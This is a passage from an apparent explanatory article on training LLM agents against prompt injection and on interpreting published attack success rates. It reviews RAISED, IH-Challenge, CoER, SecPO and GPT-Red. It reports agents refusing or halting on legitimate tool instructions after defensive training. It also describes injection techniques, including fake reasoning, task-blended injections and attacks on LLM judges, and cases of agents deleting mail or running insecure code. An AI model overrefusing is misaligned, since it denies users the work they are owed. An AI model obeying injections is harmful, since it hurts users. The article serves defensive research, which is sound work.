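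This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers under better conditions. In principle, two notes work better than one because any note changes the prompt's form as well as its content. With only the "ignore" note, the agent might earn reward for a side effect such as ending its reasoning early. Both notes have the same format and quote the same injection, so these side effects should largely cancel out.

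He and colleagues added these parts one at a time, using an unfamiliar fixed attack on 420 scenarios and 97 clean tasks. Converted from percentages to counts, the results for Qwen3-4B are:

| Training | Attacks that succeeded, of 420 | User tasks finished under attack, of 420 | Clean tasks finished, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 194 | 134 | 60 |
| Completion reward | 15 | 191 | 58 |
| With the two checks added | 10 | 239 | 59 |
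| With the token reward added | 6 | 244 | 63 |

Benign utility rose from 61.86% before training to 64.95% with the full method, a difference of three tasks. Judging by the last two rows, the token reward added four tasks. Either difference could easily be chance. The two checks had a much clearer effect, since the agent finished 48 more tasks under attack after learning to make them. The safest conclusion is that the full method avoided the loss of ordinary ability, and that the explicit reasoning did the most to help the agent finish tasks under attack.

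The results on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, were more mixed. After training, it completed 92.78% of clean tasks, almost the same as the 93.81% before. But under one of the searching attacks, it finished 35 of 40 user tasks, compared with 39 before training.

### RAISED and legitimate instructions

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) describes a kind of halting that none of the rewards above would necessarily prevent. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password without further help, and a tool returns the verification code the agent needs. The undefended model enters the code and changes the password, but a model trained against injections stops and asks the user for the code.

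Researchers have found that models trained by supervised fine-tuning and by SecAlign++, the preference-training method behind Meta-SecAlign, can fail to follow legitimate instructions in tool responses. Both methods train the model not to follow injected instructions but give it few examples of legitimate ones. The agent can therefore do well in training by using tool responses only as information and never following instructions in them. A reward for completing the task would penalise this, but only in tasks that the agent can't finish without following legitimate instructions in tool responses.

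RAISED trains a model without reinforcement learning, on tasks that a frozen copy of the model writes. For each task, the copy writes a small working environment with tools, a user request and a program that checks for success. Dhouib and colleagues steer it towards tasks in which a tool response reveals a necessary step or a way to recover from an error. The copy then solves the task. In a separate call, without seeing the user's request, it writes an injection and chooses where to put it in a tool response.

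A second copy, the student, reads the recorded solution with and without the injection. In both cases it learns to predict what the frozen copy predicted on the clean version, by minimising

Σᵢ KL( qᵢ ‖ p(· | hᵢ′) )

where qᵢ gives the frozen copy's probabilities for token i, p gives the student's, and hᵢ′ is the text up to that point, with or without the injection. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The verification code appears in both versions and the injection in only one, so the student learns to act on the code and disregard the injection.

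Training a student only on recorded solutions doesn't require groups of rollouts that contain both successes and failures, so the student learns from every token even if the injection would never have worked. But the student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and it inherits those of the model that produced the solutions.

The figures below are percentages for Gemma-4-12B. AgentDyn is the benchmark whose third-party content may include instructions that the agent has to follow.

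| Training | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: utility under attack | AgentDojo: ASR by scenario | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: utility under attack | AgentDyn: ASR by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 46.2 | 1.0 |
| RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 1.6 |

SecAlign++ lowered the agent's benign utility by 7 percentage points on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn, as one would expect if the agent had become reluctant to follow legitimate instructions. But the SecAlign++ agent did better than the undefended one on four of five other tests of tool use without injections, and its score on a set of office tasks rose from 55.9 to 66.0. A developer who measures benign utility only on tests like these can therefore miss the failure.

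RAISED had a less consistent advantage on another model, Nemotron-3-Nano. Its benign utility on AgentDojo was 50.2% with both methods, and under attack the SecAlign++ agent finished slightly more tasks than the RAISED agent (47.7% vs. 46.4%). But attacks succeeded in 4.0% of scenarios against the SecAlign++ agent and in 0.5% against the RAISED agent.

Dhouib and colleagues also measured how much each kind of training changed Gemma's predictions on 500 ordinary questions. With the same training data, supervised fine-tuning changed them 44 times as much as self-distillation did, and preference training changed them 29 times as much. The results show that a developer can reduce halting without designing a reward. However, the researchers did not compare RAISED with reinforcement learning, and they fixed all their attacks in advance, so it is unclear how such an agent would fare against an attacker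 who adapts.

### When the grader is wrong

All these rewards depend on correct grades, and grading mistakes do more damage as the agent improves. Suppose the agent ignores the injection and finishes the task in all eight rollouts of a group. It should learn nothing from that group, but if the grader wrongly fails one rollout, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight, and the agent learns from a difference that doesn't exist. A grader that fails 5% of good rollouts at random would make at least one such mistake in about a third of these groups.

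Some mistakes come from ambiguous rules. OpenAI's attackers exploited one when they asked for a reply in Chinese, and attacks on agents can be ambiguous too. Yang and colleagues built the LatentDojo test set from injections that CoDeL's search had found. One adds a false correction to a landlord's notice, so that an extra payment looks like part of the rent increase the user has asked the agent to handle. The grader counts the payment as a successful attack, but almost the only sign of the attack is that the account number differs from the landlord's. If the agent trains on many false corrections and no genuine ones, it may learn to ignore all corrections.

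A developer can find ambiguous rules by breaking down the attack success rate by attack goal and having people read the attacks that still succeed. Training should reduce the success rate of attacks that exploit real weaknesses, but an ambiguous rule can keep the measured rate above zero for every version of the agent. Wallace and colleagues say that ambiguity and grading noise sometimes prevent any model from reaching a perfect score. When they reran a set of human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, which a human reviewer found to be a grading error.

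Language-model judges introduce another risk, because they may read the same injected text as the agent. CoDeL's safety judge receives part of the injection, labelled as the attack. That should help it recognise when the agent has obeyed the injection, but it also gives the attacker a way to influence the judge. CoDeL's search keeps injections that the attack judge marks as successful. If an injection caused that judge to report a success wrongly, the search would keep it even though the agent had not obeyed it, and the agent could then train on it.

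Yang and colleagues report no such case. They compared each of their three judges with human labels on 80 examples per benchmark and found 90% to 95% agreement, but they didn't test injections aimed at the judges. Comparing the judge's verdicts with a program's check of the mailbox or bank account after the same rollouts would reveal the problem. If the two disagree more often as the search continues, the attacker is probably learning to fool the judge.

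Even ordinary errors limit what a judge can measure. On AgentDojo, the judge used to detect successful attacks wrongly marked 2 of 40 failed attacks as successful. That 5% error rate is about the same as CoDeL's final attack success rate of 4.2%. If this judge also scored the final tests, as seems likely, most of the remaining successes could be grading errors.

An agent can also earn good grades merely by learning what planted text looks like. To test for this, Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that each request looked like part of the normal work and took effect several steps later. They kept the attacker's goal, the insertion point and the target tool the same. The number of successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign, and from 4 to 26 against TSGuard, a separate model that checks an agent's actions. A defence that recognised what the attacker wanted should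 have done about as well on both versions, so a large gap between them suggests that a defence relies on how attacks look.

The opposite test uses genuine instructions that sound urgent or official, such as a bank's request for a confirmation code. An agent that has learned to recognize planted text by how it looks will refuse some of these instructions, so its benign utility on such tasks will fall even if its attack success rate (ASR) is close to zero.

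## What the training achieves in controlled comparisons

A researcher can measure the effect of injection training by training a copy of a model and attacking both versions in the same way. Most claims about products rest on a weaker comparison between a company's newest model and its older ones, which also differ in size, training data and general ability. OpenAI published a before-and-after experiment on a small model in March 2026 and a series of product comparisons in July.

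### GPT-5-Mini before and after

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5-Mini OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of a model's instructions. The system message comes first, followed by the developer, the user and the tool response. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that source i would accept. Going down the ranking,

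Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If a developer bans a word and the user asks for a sentence containing it, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should follow the developer. But this rule applies only when instructions conflict. An injected request to forward a tax return doesn't conflict with the user's request for a summary, because an agent could do both. Taken literally, the rule would let the agent obey the injection, so it was far from certain that a model trained on conflicts would also resist injections.

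Each training task combines a simple rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying in a certain format, with a program that checks whether the reply obeyed it. An attacker model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and can test drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini before submitting one. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it revises them against a model that keeps improving. Guo and colleagues also mixed in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to protect GPT-5-Mini's other abilities.

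| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injections in tool responses resisted, OpenAI's internal set | 44% | 100% |
| Score on CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes such injections | 88% | 91% |
| Training-style tasks broken by human attackers | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat comparisons won against OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |
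| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The result on the internal set is the most striking, because the exercises were so unlike an agent's work. Its attacks try to make an agent send malicious emails or take other harmful actions, much like the exploit OpenAI found in Atlas. However, they are fixed, and a set on which every attack fails can't measure further progress. On the public test, the gain was only three percentage points.

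The human attackers could revise their attempts. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people and offered a bounty, usually $510, split among those who broke a given model on a given type of task. The attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original, so the drop in their success probably understates the improvement. But they attacked the simple chat exercises, not an agent with tools.

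Guo and colleagues then froze the trained model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed gradually throughout training, so the model still had weaknesses that an attacker could learn to find.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the last three results in the table under the heading "No capability regressions", although two of them fell. The drops are modest, but they are in how much people like the model's replies, which users would notice. None of these tests measures an agent's benign utility, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5-Mini became more likely to abandon a task after reading something suspicious.

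To guard against excessive refusal, Guo and colleagues included training tasks with harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the developer has said isn't confidential. The model fails these tasks if it refuses. Removing them from training raised average robustness from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the score on legitimate requests from 95.0% to 83.1% and the helpfulness score from 77.3% to 61.3%.

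### Training attacker and agent together

In IH-Challenge, the attacker did not learn and its target did not carry out agent tasks. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (ARLAS, 2025) instead trains an attacker and an agent together in a zero-sum game, on browser tasks and on AgentDojo, according to Hashmi and colleagues. The agent faces all earlier versions of the attacker as well as the current one, which should keep it from forgetting how to resist old attacks.

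*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the benefit of ARLAS's training on AgentDojo at only 1%, even against weak fixed attacks. *SecPO* promotes a rival method, but the figure comes from ARLAS's own results. The gain could be small because the training did little, or because the fixed attacks seldom worked before training.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains from a longer procedure in *CoER*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks in seven domains, including banking, shopping and travel. Their attacker can write several injections during one task. If the agent ignores the first, the attacker sees what the agent did instead and can adapt the next one.

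CoER has three stages. Zhang and colleagues first teach the attacker by supervised fine-tuning on successful attacks that two stronger models wrote. In the second stage, they train attacker and agent together by reinforcement learning. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing the task without obeying the injection, −0.2 for failing the task safely and −1 for obeying. Each side sometimes plays against saved earlier versions of the other. In the third stage, the trained attackers try to hijack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the agent is trained to imitate the rollouts in which those models finish the task safely.

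The table gives percentages averaged over three evaluation runs. In every version, the agent's weights stay fixed during testing, and the same attacker adapts its injections within each of 1,187 tasks. Safe completion means the agent finished the user's task and didn't carry out the attacker's.

| Training | Benign utility | ASR by task | Safe completion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 41.3 | 39.6 |
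| Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks | 75.6 | 31.0 | 46.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with a learning attacker | 80.0 | 28.1 | 52.9 |
| The same, with earlier opponents added | 79.2 | 25.8 | 54.8 |
| All three stages | 80.5 | 0.2 | 76.2 |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped agents resist prompt injections, and it helped more when the attacker learned too. Even so, the attacker still succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks. Imitation learning then reduced that rate to nearly zero, with no loss of benign utility.

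Some of that resistance probably came from the two stronger models. On the same tasks, the attacker succeeded only 0.42% of the time against GLM-5.2 and 5.05% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Pro, though Zhang and colleagues had trained neither. A small model can learn from a larger one that already resists the attacks, but a company training the strongest model available has no such teacher and would have to rely on its own model's successful rollouts or on people.

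### Whether reinforcement learning is what helps

Zhang and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate the effects of the training stages. They trained versions of the agent with and without reinforcement learning, using demonstrations collected either under fixed attacks or under the trained attackers. All versions had the same source models, number of demonstrations and number of training updates. The table shows how many of the 1,187 tasks ended in a successful attack.

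| | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 178 | 71 |
| Reinforcement learning, then imitation | 107 | 3 |

Reinforcement learning alone left roughly 300 successful attacks, and imitation alone left fewer, even with fixed attacks. In PIPETTE, agents trained by imitation were also harder to hijack than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still helped here, by giving the agent a better starting point and by producing the attackers that made the demonstrations more useful.

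Results on AgentLAB, an outside benchmark, are more favourable to reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 wrote and adapted the injections, so the agent faced an attacker that had played no part in its training. Attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time before training, 15.8% after reinforcement learning and 14.1% after the imitation stage, so nearly all the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The imitation stage may therefore have taught the agent more about CoER's own attackers than about attackers in general. On AgentDyn's standard attacks, however, both stages made a large difference. The attack success rate fell from 31.8% to 17.1% after reinforcement learning, then to 2.5% after the imitation stage.

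SecPO provides a test from the other side, because it trains a defender with no reinforcement learning at all. It builds on Meta-SecAlign, and the two papers share a lead author, Sizhe Chen. In that method's preference training, the loss compares the model with a frozen copy that is reading the same poisoned input. Chen and colleagues point out that the frozen copy is itself easily fooled, so the loss partly ties the new model to insecure behaviour. They let the frozen copy read the clean input instead, and minimise

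−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|c)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|c)] )

where c is the input without the injection and the other symbols have the same meaning as in SecAlign's loss.

Suppose, for illustration, that the frozen copy gives the good answer a probability of 0.1 and the bad answer 0.6 on the poisoned input, and 0.5 and 0.001 on the clean input. At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the expression inside σ is zero under the old loss. Under the new loss, with β at 0.1, it is 0.1 × [log(0.1/0.5) − log(0.6/0.001)] = −0.80. This raises the factor that sets the strength of the update from 0.50 under the old loss to 0.69 under the new one. When an injection hardly affects the frozen copy, the two losses give nearly the same update, so SecPO concentrates on the injections that most shift the frozen copy from the good answer toward the bad one.

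Chen and colleagues also replaced Meta-SecAlign's simple training injections with stronger ones. For each example, a prompted attacker model had 240 attempts to find an injection that worked on the current version of the model being trained. They ran this search while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. They then used the resulting injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, without searching again.

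The two changes can be judged separately. The figures below are the percentages of test examples on which an attack succeeded. The first two attackers searched for a working injection, with up to 800 attempts per example. The third, a PISmith attacker, was trained by reinforcement learning separately against each defender and had 10 attempts per example.

| Model and attacker | Meta-SecAlign | With stronger training injections | With the new loss as well |
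|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, genetic search | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama, tree search | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama, PISmith | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen, genetic search | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, tree search | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen, PISmith | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

None of the training injections came from these attackers. The test examples are single exchanges rather than agent tasks, but the resistance also held on agent tasks in AgentDojo. Across 80 AgentDojo scenarios with 800 attempts each, the genetic search succeeded against the undefended Qwen model in 65, the Meta-SecAlign version in 63 and the SecPO version in 7. SecPO's benign utility on AgentDojo was 90.7%, compared with 89.7% for the undefended model. In all their AgentDojo tests, Chen and colleagues used a safeguard that repeats the user's request, so even the undefended model had some protection.

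SecPO shows that a developer can get strong resistance, and keep the agent useful, without reinforcement learning on the defender. But it doesn't show that preference training is better, because nobody has trained the same model on the same injections with both methods and attacked both versions equally hard. SecPO's figures and CoER's come from different models, attackers and budgets, so ranking the methods by their final percentages would be a mistake.

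The quality of the training injections seems to matter more than the training method. Chen and colleagues tried their injections in SecOPD, a different method in which the model learns from its own answers. With everything else unchanged, the genetic search's success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4%. Trained attackers also improved the demonstrations in CoER, whether or not the agent had first been trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may be most useful to developers for producing strong attacks, or for training an agent when no better model is available to imitate.

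### GPT-5.6 and the attacks kept out of training

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in both the reinforcement learning and the testing of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues ran each attack several times against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the half that succeeded less often and tested it on the half that succeeded more often.

Holding out the strongest attacks is a harder test than the usual random sample, since the model has to resist attacks stronger than any in its training set. But GPT-Red tailors its attacks to particular defenders, and they often fail against others. Some of the strongest attacks may have exploited weaknesses that GPT-5.6 never had, which would make the test easier than it sounds.

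Wallace and colleagues also held out one dataset, with its own tasks and scenarios, from each kind of work in the training set, such as web search and function calling. They left coding out of this training entirely, so GPT-5.6 had learned to write code but had not practised resisting GPT-Red's injections while doing so.

As the defender, GPT-5.6 raised its success rate above 50% across the held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks, and reached 89% on the best of them. At the lower end, it still failed on nearly half of the test. These results don't predict how often it would fail in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult attacks and ran them without the safeguards that surround its products. They do show that GPT-5.6 remains vulnerable to strong attacks that are new to it.

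GPT-5.6 did better in a rerun of a public competition from 2025. OpenAI copied the competition's scenarios and had GPT-Red attack each model from GPT-5.3 onwards, testing drafts of its attacks on the model as it went. GPT-Red's success rate fell with every release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. This is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded could be higher. OpenAI also reports in its announcement that GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 on 84% of the same scenarios, but that figure is a share of scenarios, not attempts, so it isn't directly comparable.

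The largest improvement was against fake reasoning, in which the attacker imitates the defender's private reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of direct injections of this kind, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red can also hide fake reasoning in a search result, but Wallace and colleagues don't report the same comparison for agents.

GPT-5.6 had also probably been trained on this kind of attack. An early version of GPT-Red discovered it, and OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from those early versions for several releases. The test attacks came from another attacker that specialised in fake reasoning, so they probably used the same method with new details. The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% is therefore best read as evidence that OpenAI can fix a weakness once it has found one.

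### What else changed between the models

The product comparison combines the effect of GPT-Red with other factors. GPT-5.6 is newer and more capable than GPT-5.1, which could by itself change how often attacks succeed. OpenAI also used other robustness training, such as the instruction-hierarchy exercises.

Results from CoER and SecPO suggest how misleading such a comparison can be. CoER's attacker succeeded on 41.3% of tasks against the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, but on only 7.8% against Qwen3.6-27B, a larger and later model in the same family. Someone who knew only these two numbers might credit the developer with an excellent defence. Part of the difference could come from the attacker, which was built on the smaller model and may have known its weaknesses best. And when Chen and colleagues attacked the same 27-billion-parameter model with 800 attempts per scenario, they broke it in 65 of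 80. (They had switched off its reasoning and used different tasks, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.)

For indirect injections, the earliest baseline is GPT-5.3, which had already trained on attacks from an earlier version of GPT-Red. The improvement from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 therefore excludes any gains from that earlier training.

GPT-Red also supplied training attacks for GPT-5.6 and then ran several of the tests. Its training had ended by then, so in the competition scenarios it used strategies it had already learned, which GPT-5.6 had trained against. A low success rate would be expected if the training worked, but also if GPT-5.6 had learned little more than to recognise GPT-Red's usual strategies. OpenAI's held-out datasets don't rule out the second explanation, because they test GPT-5.6 on new tasks but with the same attacker.

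GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition. This is a useful check because people wrote them without GPT-Red, but they wrote them against earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. Training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, as Guo and colleagues did with GPT-5-Mini, would be a better check. Wallace and colleagues report no such test, although they plan to train stronger attackers.

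There is still a reasonable case that GPT-Red helped. OpenAI's controlled experiment on a smaller model found that defenders became most robust when the attacker learned alongside them, and CoER's results support this. GPT-5.6 also improved most against a type of attack that GPT-Red discovered, which is hard to explain by general progress alone. The size of GPT-Red's contribution is unknown, but OpenAI could estimate it without repeating all of GPT-5.6's training. It could take one checkpoint of a production model, train it twice on the same tasks, once with GPT-Red's injections and once without, and attack both versions with something other than GPT-Red.

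### Familiar attacks, new attacks and new kinds of work

Training works best against attacks similar to those the model trained on. CoER reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 13.1% to 0.4%. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Agents can also stay resistant to earlier attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested the finished CoER agent against four attackers saved during training. With a single attempt, the attack succeeded on 3 of the 1,187 tasks. With two attempts from each attacker, at least one succeeded on 59 tasks, so repeated attempts help even attackers the agent has trained against.

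Against new attacks of the same general kind, the agents improve less and the results depend heavily on the attacker. Zhang and colleagues kept training an attacker by reinforcement learning against the finished CoER agent, and its success rate never rose above 0.59%. This may partly be because the attacker learned poorly, since an attacker learns little when almost every attempt fails. GPT-5.4 did far better on AgentLAB without being trained for the purpose. SecPO held up well against three unfamiliar attackers, though two of them succeeded on more than a tenth of the examples.

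The attacks that still succeed tend to look like part of the user's task. On DTaP-Bench, a set of 1,838 agent scenarios, 140 attacks succeeded against SecPO's Qwen model, and in 75 of them the agent also finished the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a software environment, and text in a project's README file described an extra piece of code as necessary for the tests. The agent made the repair, then wrote and ran the extra code, which was insecure. Training against attacks that try to replace the user's task may do little to stop attacks that appear to be part of it.

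Resistance can carry over to kinds of work that weren't in the training. After training on chat exercises, GPT-5-Mini resisted injections in tool responses. SecPO's training included no images, yet its Qwen model resisted every visual injection in a test with three attack goals and up to 1,600 attempts, while injections succeeded against the undefended model 80% to 100% of the time. There is less evidence that resistance carries over after reinforcement learning on agent tasks. CoER's main tests cover the same seven domains as its training. GPT-5.6 is the only case in which a developer kept a whole kind of agent work, coding, out of a product's injection training. The coding tasks belong to the set of tests on which GPT-5.6's success rate ranged from just over half to 89%.

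## Reading the attack success rates that developers publish

People choosing an agent rarely see a controlled comparison. They usually see a percentage in a system card or an announcement, such as Anthropic's 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser. To interpret a figure like that, a reader needs to know:

- what the developer counted, and out of what total
- how many attempts the attacker had
- whether the attacker could adapt to the model being tested
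- whether safeguards were on
- how many different scenarios the attempts covered

The way a developer measures an attack success rate can change the figure more than training does. Anthropic has published rates of 0% and later 28% for the same model operating a computer, because it switched to a stronger attacker in between.

### Anthropic's chart of November 2025

When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic published success rates for injections against its browser extension. The figures are percentages of attacks:

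| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With the improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

Each row describes one model with fixed weights, so the fall from left to right comes from the safeguards. They cut the attack success rate by more than 80% for both models, from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and from 13.8% to 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5. Any effect of training appears only in the differences between rows. Without safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.5 is 42% lower than for Sonnet 4.5, and some of that gap may come from differences other than training. A reader who compared Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards to Opus 4.5 with them would see a fall from 13.8% to 1.4% and could easily credit training with all of it.

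The separation isn't perfect. One of the safeguards is a classifier that scans outside content and adjusts Claude's behaviour when it suspects an injection. This may work better if training improves how Claude responds to the intervention.

The two Sonnet models have the same model-only rate. If Sonnet 4.5 was the first Claude to receive reinforcement learning against malicious inputs, that training made no visible difference on this test.

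According to the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic divides the number of successful attacks by the number the model encountered, because models take different routes through a website and some never reach the page containing the injection. Anthropic used another Claude model, Haiku 4.5, to judge whether each attack had succeeded. It found that Haiku 4.5 sometimes counted a failed attack as a success but almost never missed a real one, so the true rates may be slightly lower than those in the chart.

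The attacker was an automated system that tried and combined techniques that had worked before, with 100 attempts in each environment.

### A hundred attempts at the same inbox

The 1.4% is a rate per attack, and this attacker had 100 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.014 and n = 100, that comes to about 76%. For Opus 4.5 without safeguards, at 8.0%, it is over 99.9%.

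But attempts in one environment aren't independent, because they share the same page, user request and attack goal. If the agent is summarising email and the injections tell it to forward a tax return, nearly all 100 may fail because the request is out of place. On another page, where the attacker's request looks like part of the job, dozens may succeed.

Suppose the test had 25 environments with 100 attempts in each, and 35 of the 2,500 attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt would be 1.4%. The chart doesn't show whether all 35 successes came from one environment, which would mean the attacker broke 4% of the environments, or were spread across all 25, which would mean it broke 100%.

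The figure of 25 is close to what the chart implies. Each bar covers roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, or only 22 to 32 environments at 100 attempts each. There may have been more environments, since Anthropic left out injections that the model never encountered. The number of environments matters more than the number of attempts for judging how far the result generalises, because the hundredth attempt on one inbox adds little evidence about a different inbox.

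Anthropic's later cards give both counts, so a reader can check how inaccurate the independence formula is. All the models in this table used extended thinking, in which Claude reasons at length before acting, and none had safeguards.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken, if attempts were independent | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 10 | 6.40% | 48% | 18.8% |
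| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% | 98% | 62.8% |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7.1% |

The formula overestimates every time, often by a factor of two or more. So 76% is too high for Opus 4.5 in November unless those environments were unusually alike. Nobody can work out the real figure from the chart.

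The last two rows have almost the same rate per attempt. In the coding test, about 45 successful attempts were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. In the computer test, all of the successes, about 15, came from one of 14 scenarios. The rate per attempt therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 had many small weaknesses in the coding test and one bad weakness in the computer test.

The rate per attempt is closer to the risk from a criminal who sends one injection to many people, while the rate per scenario is closer to the risk from someone who keeps trying to hijack one person's agent. The labels for these rates can be confusing because they differ between reports. The Opus 4.8 card gives coding results of 7.03% for "1 attempt" and 57.5% for 200 attempts, and the Opus 5 card gives the same results as 7.03% of attempts and 23 of 40 scenarios.

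Success rates in press reports may also combine several kinds of attack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic later put the rate for indirect injections alone at 16.5% after 100 attempts, without extended thinking and after corrections to the grading. The 63% figure probably includes jailbreaks and direct attacks, which the benchmark also covers.

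### Five tests in twelve months

Anthropic's browser figures don't form a reliable trend, because Anthropic changed the test between most of them. The attack success rates for the model alone were 23.6% in August 2025, 8.0% in November, 0.29% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.7% for Opus 5.

The first figure comes from the announcement of the browser extension's preview. Anthropic tried 123 test cases representing 29 attack scenarios, and 23.6% succeeded. In one successful attack, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking. With safeguards, the rate fell to 11.2%. The 23.6% rate corresponds to 29 successes in 123 cases, but no whole number of successes in 123 gives 11.2%, so that rate must come from a different number of cases or from repeated runs.

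Even 23.6% is a rough estimate. If the 123 cases were independent, 29 successful attacks would be compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 32%. But the cases came from only 29 scenarios, so the real uncertainty is greater.

In its November chart, Anthropic describes the original safeguards as the extension's launch configuration, so they should be much the same as those it tested in August. They halved the attack success rate in the August test but cut Sonnet 4's by less than a quarter in November, so the measured benefit of a safeguard also depends on the attacks used to test it.

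In February 2026, the Opus 4.6 card introduced a larger browser test, with 389 scenarios and 10 attempts at each. A program in the environment, rather than a language model, checked whether the attack had succeeded. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.5 on the new test, with the safeguards it had deployed alongside that model. The attack success rate for this combination was 0.21%, down from 1.4% on the old test in November. Since the model and, by Anthropic's description, the safeguards were the same, nearly all of this sevenfold drop probably came from the change of test.

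By the time of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's automated browser test was no longer useful because attacks on the model almost never succeeded. Anthropic then had professional testers find new attacks in 129 more complex environments. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 followed the injection in 31.5% of attempts and 62.8% of scenarios. With safeguards, those rates fell to 0.5% and 3.9%.

The older models also did badly on the new test, so the gap between 0.29% for Opus 4.6 and 31.5% does not by itself show that the newer model is worse. The attacks succeeded in 40.0% of attempts against Opus 4.7 and 50.7% against Sonnet 4.6. The testers had developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, which puts that model at a disadvantage and makes Opus 4.8 look better by comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that they may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

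On coding tasks the order was reversed. With extended thinking and no safeguards, attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 2.34% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.8 strikes a better balance because it less often mistakes harmless content for an injection. That could well be better for users, but readers can't tell from attack success rates, because an agent that abandons its work counts as safe.

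The best comparison in the sequence is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic again used 129 environments, and the Opus 4.8 results without safeguards are the same as before, which suggests that the attacks were also the same. The attack success rate per attempt fell from 31.5% to 3.70%, and the number of broken scenarios fell from 81 to 11. This is a large improvement, but only against attacks that testers had developed on an older model.

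A new Claude model is not necessarily harder to hijack than earlier ones. On the same test, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. The models' training on injections may explain much of this difference, but Anthropic doesn't say how that training differed.

| Model | Alone | With safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Attacks | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
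| Claude for Chrome preview, August 2025 | 23.6% | 11.2% | 123 test cases in all | Apparently a fixed set | 29 |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8.0% | 1.4% | 100 | Automated, from techniques that had worked before | Probably 22 to 32 |
| Opus 4.5 again, February 2026 | 5.06% | 0.21% | 10 | Automated, in newer and more varied environments | 389 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 10 | From professional testers, against Opus 4.7 | 129 |
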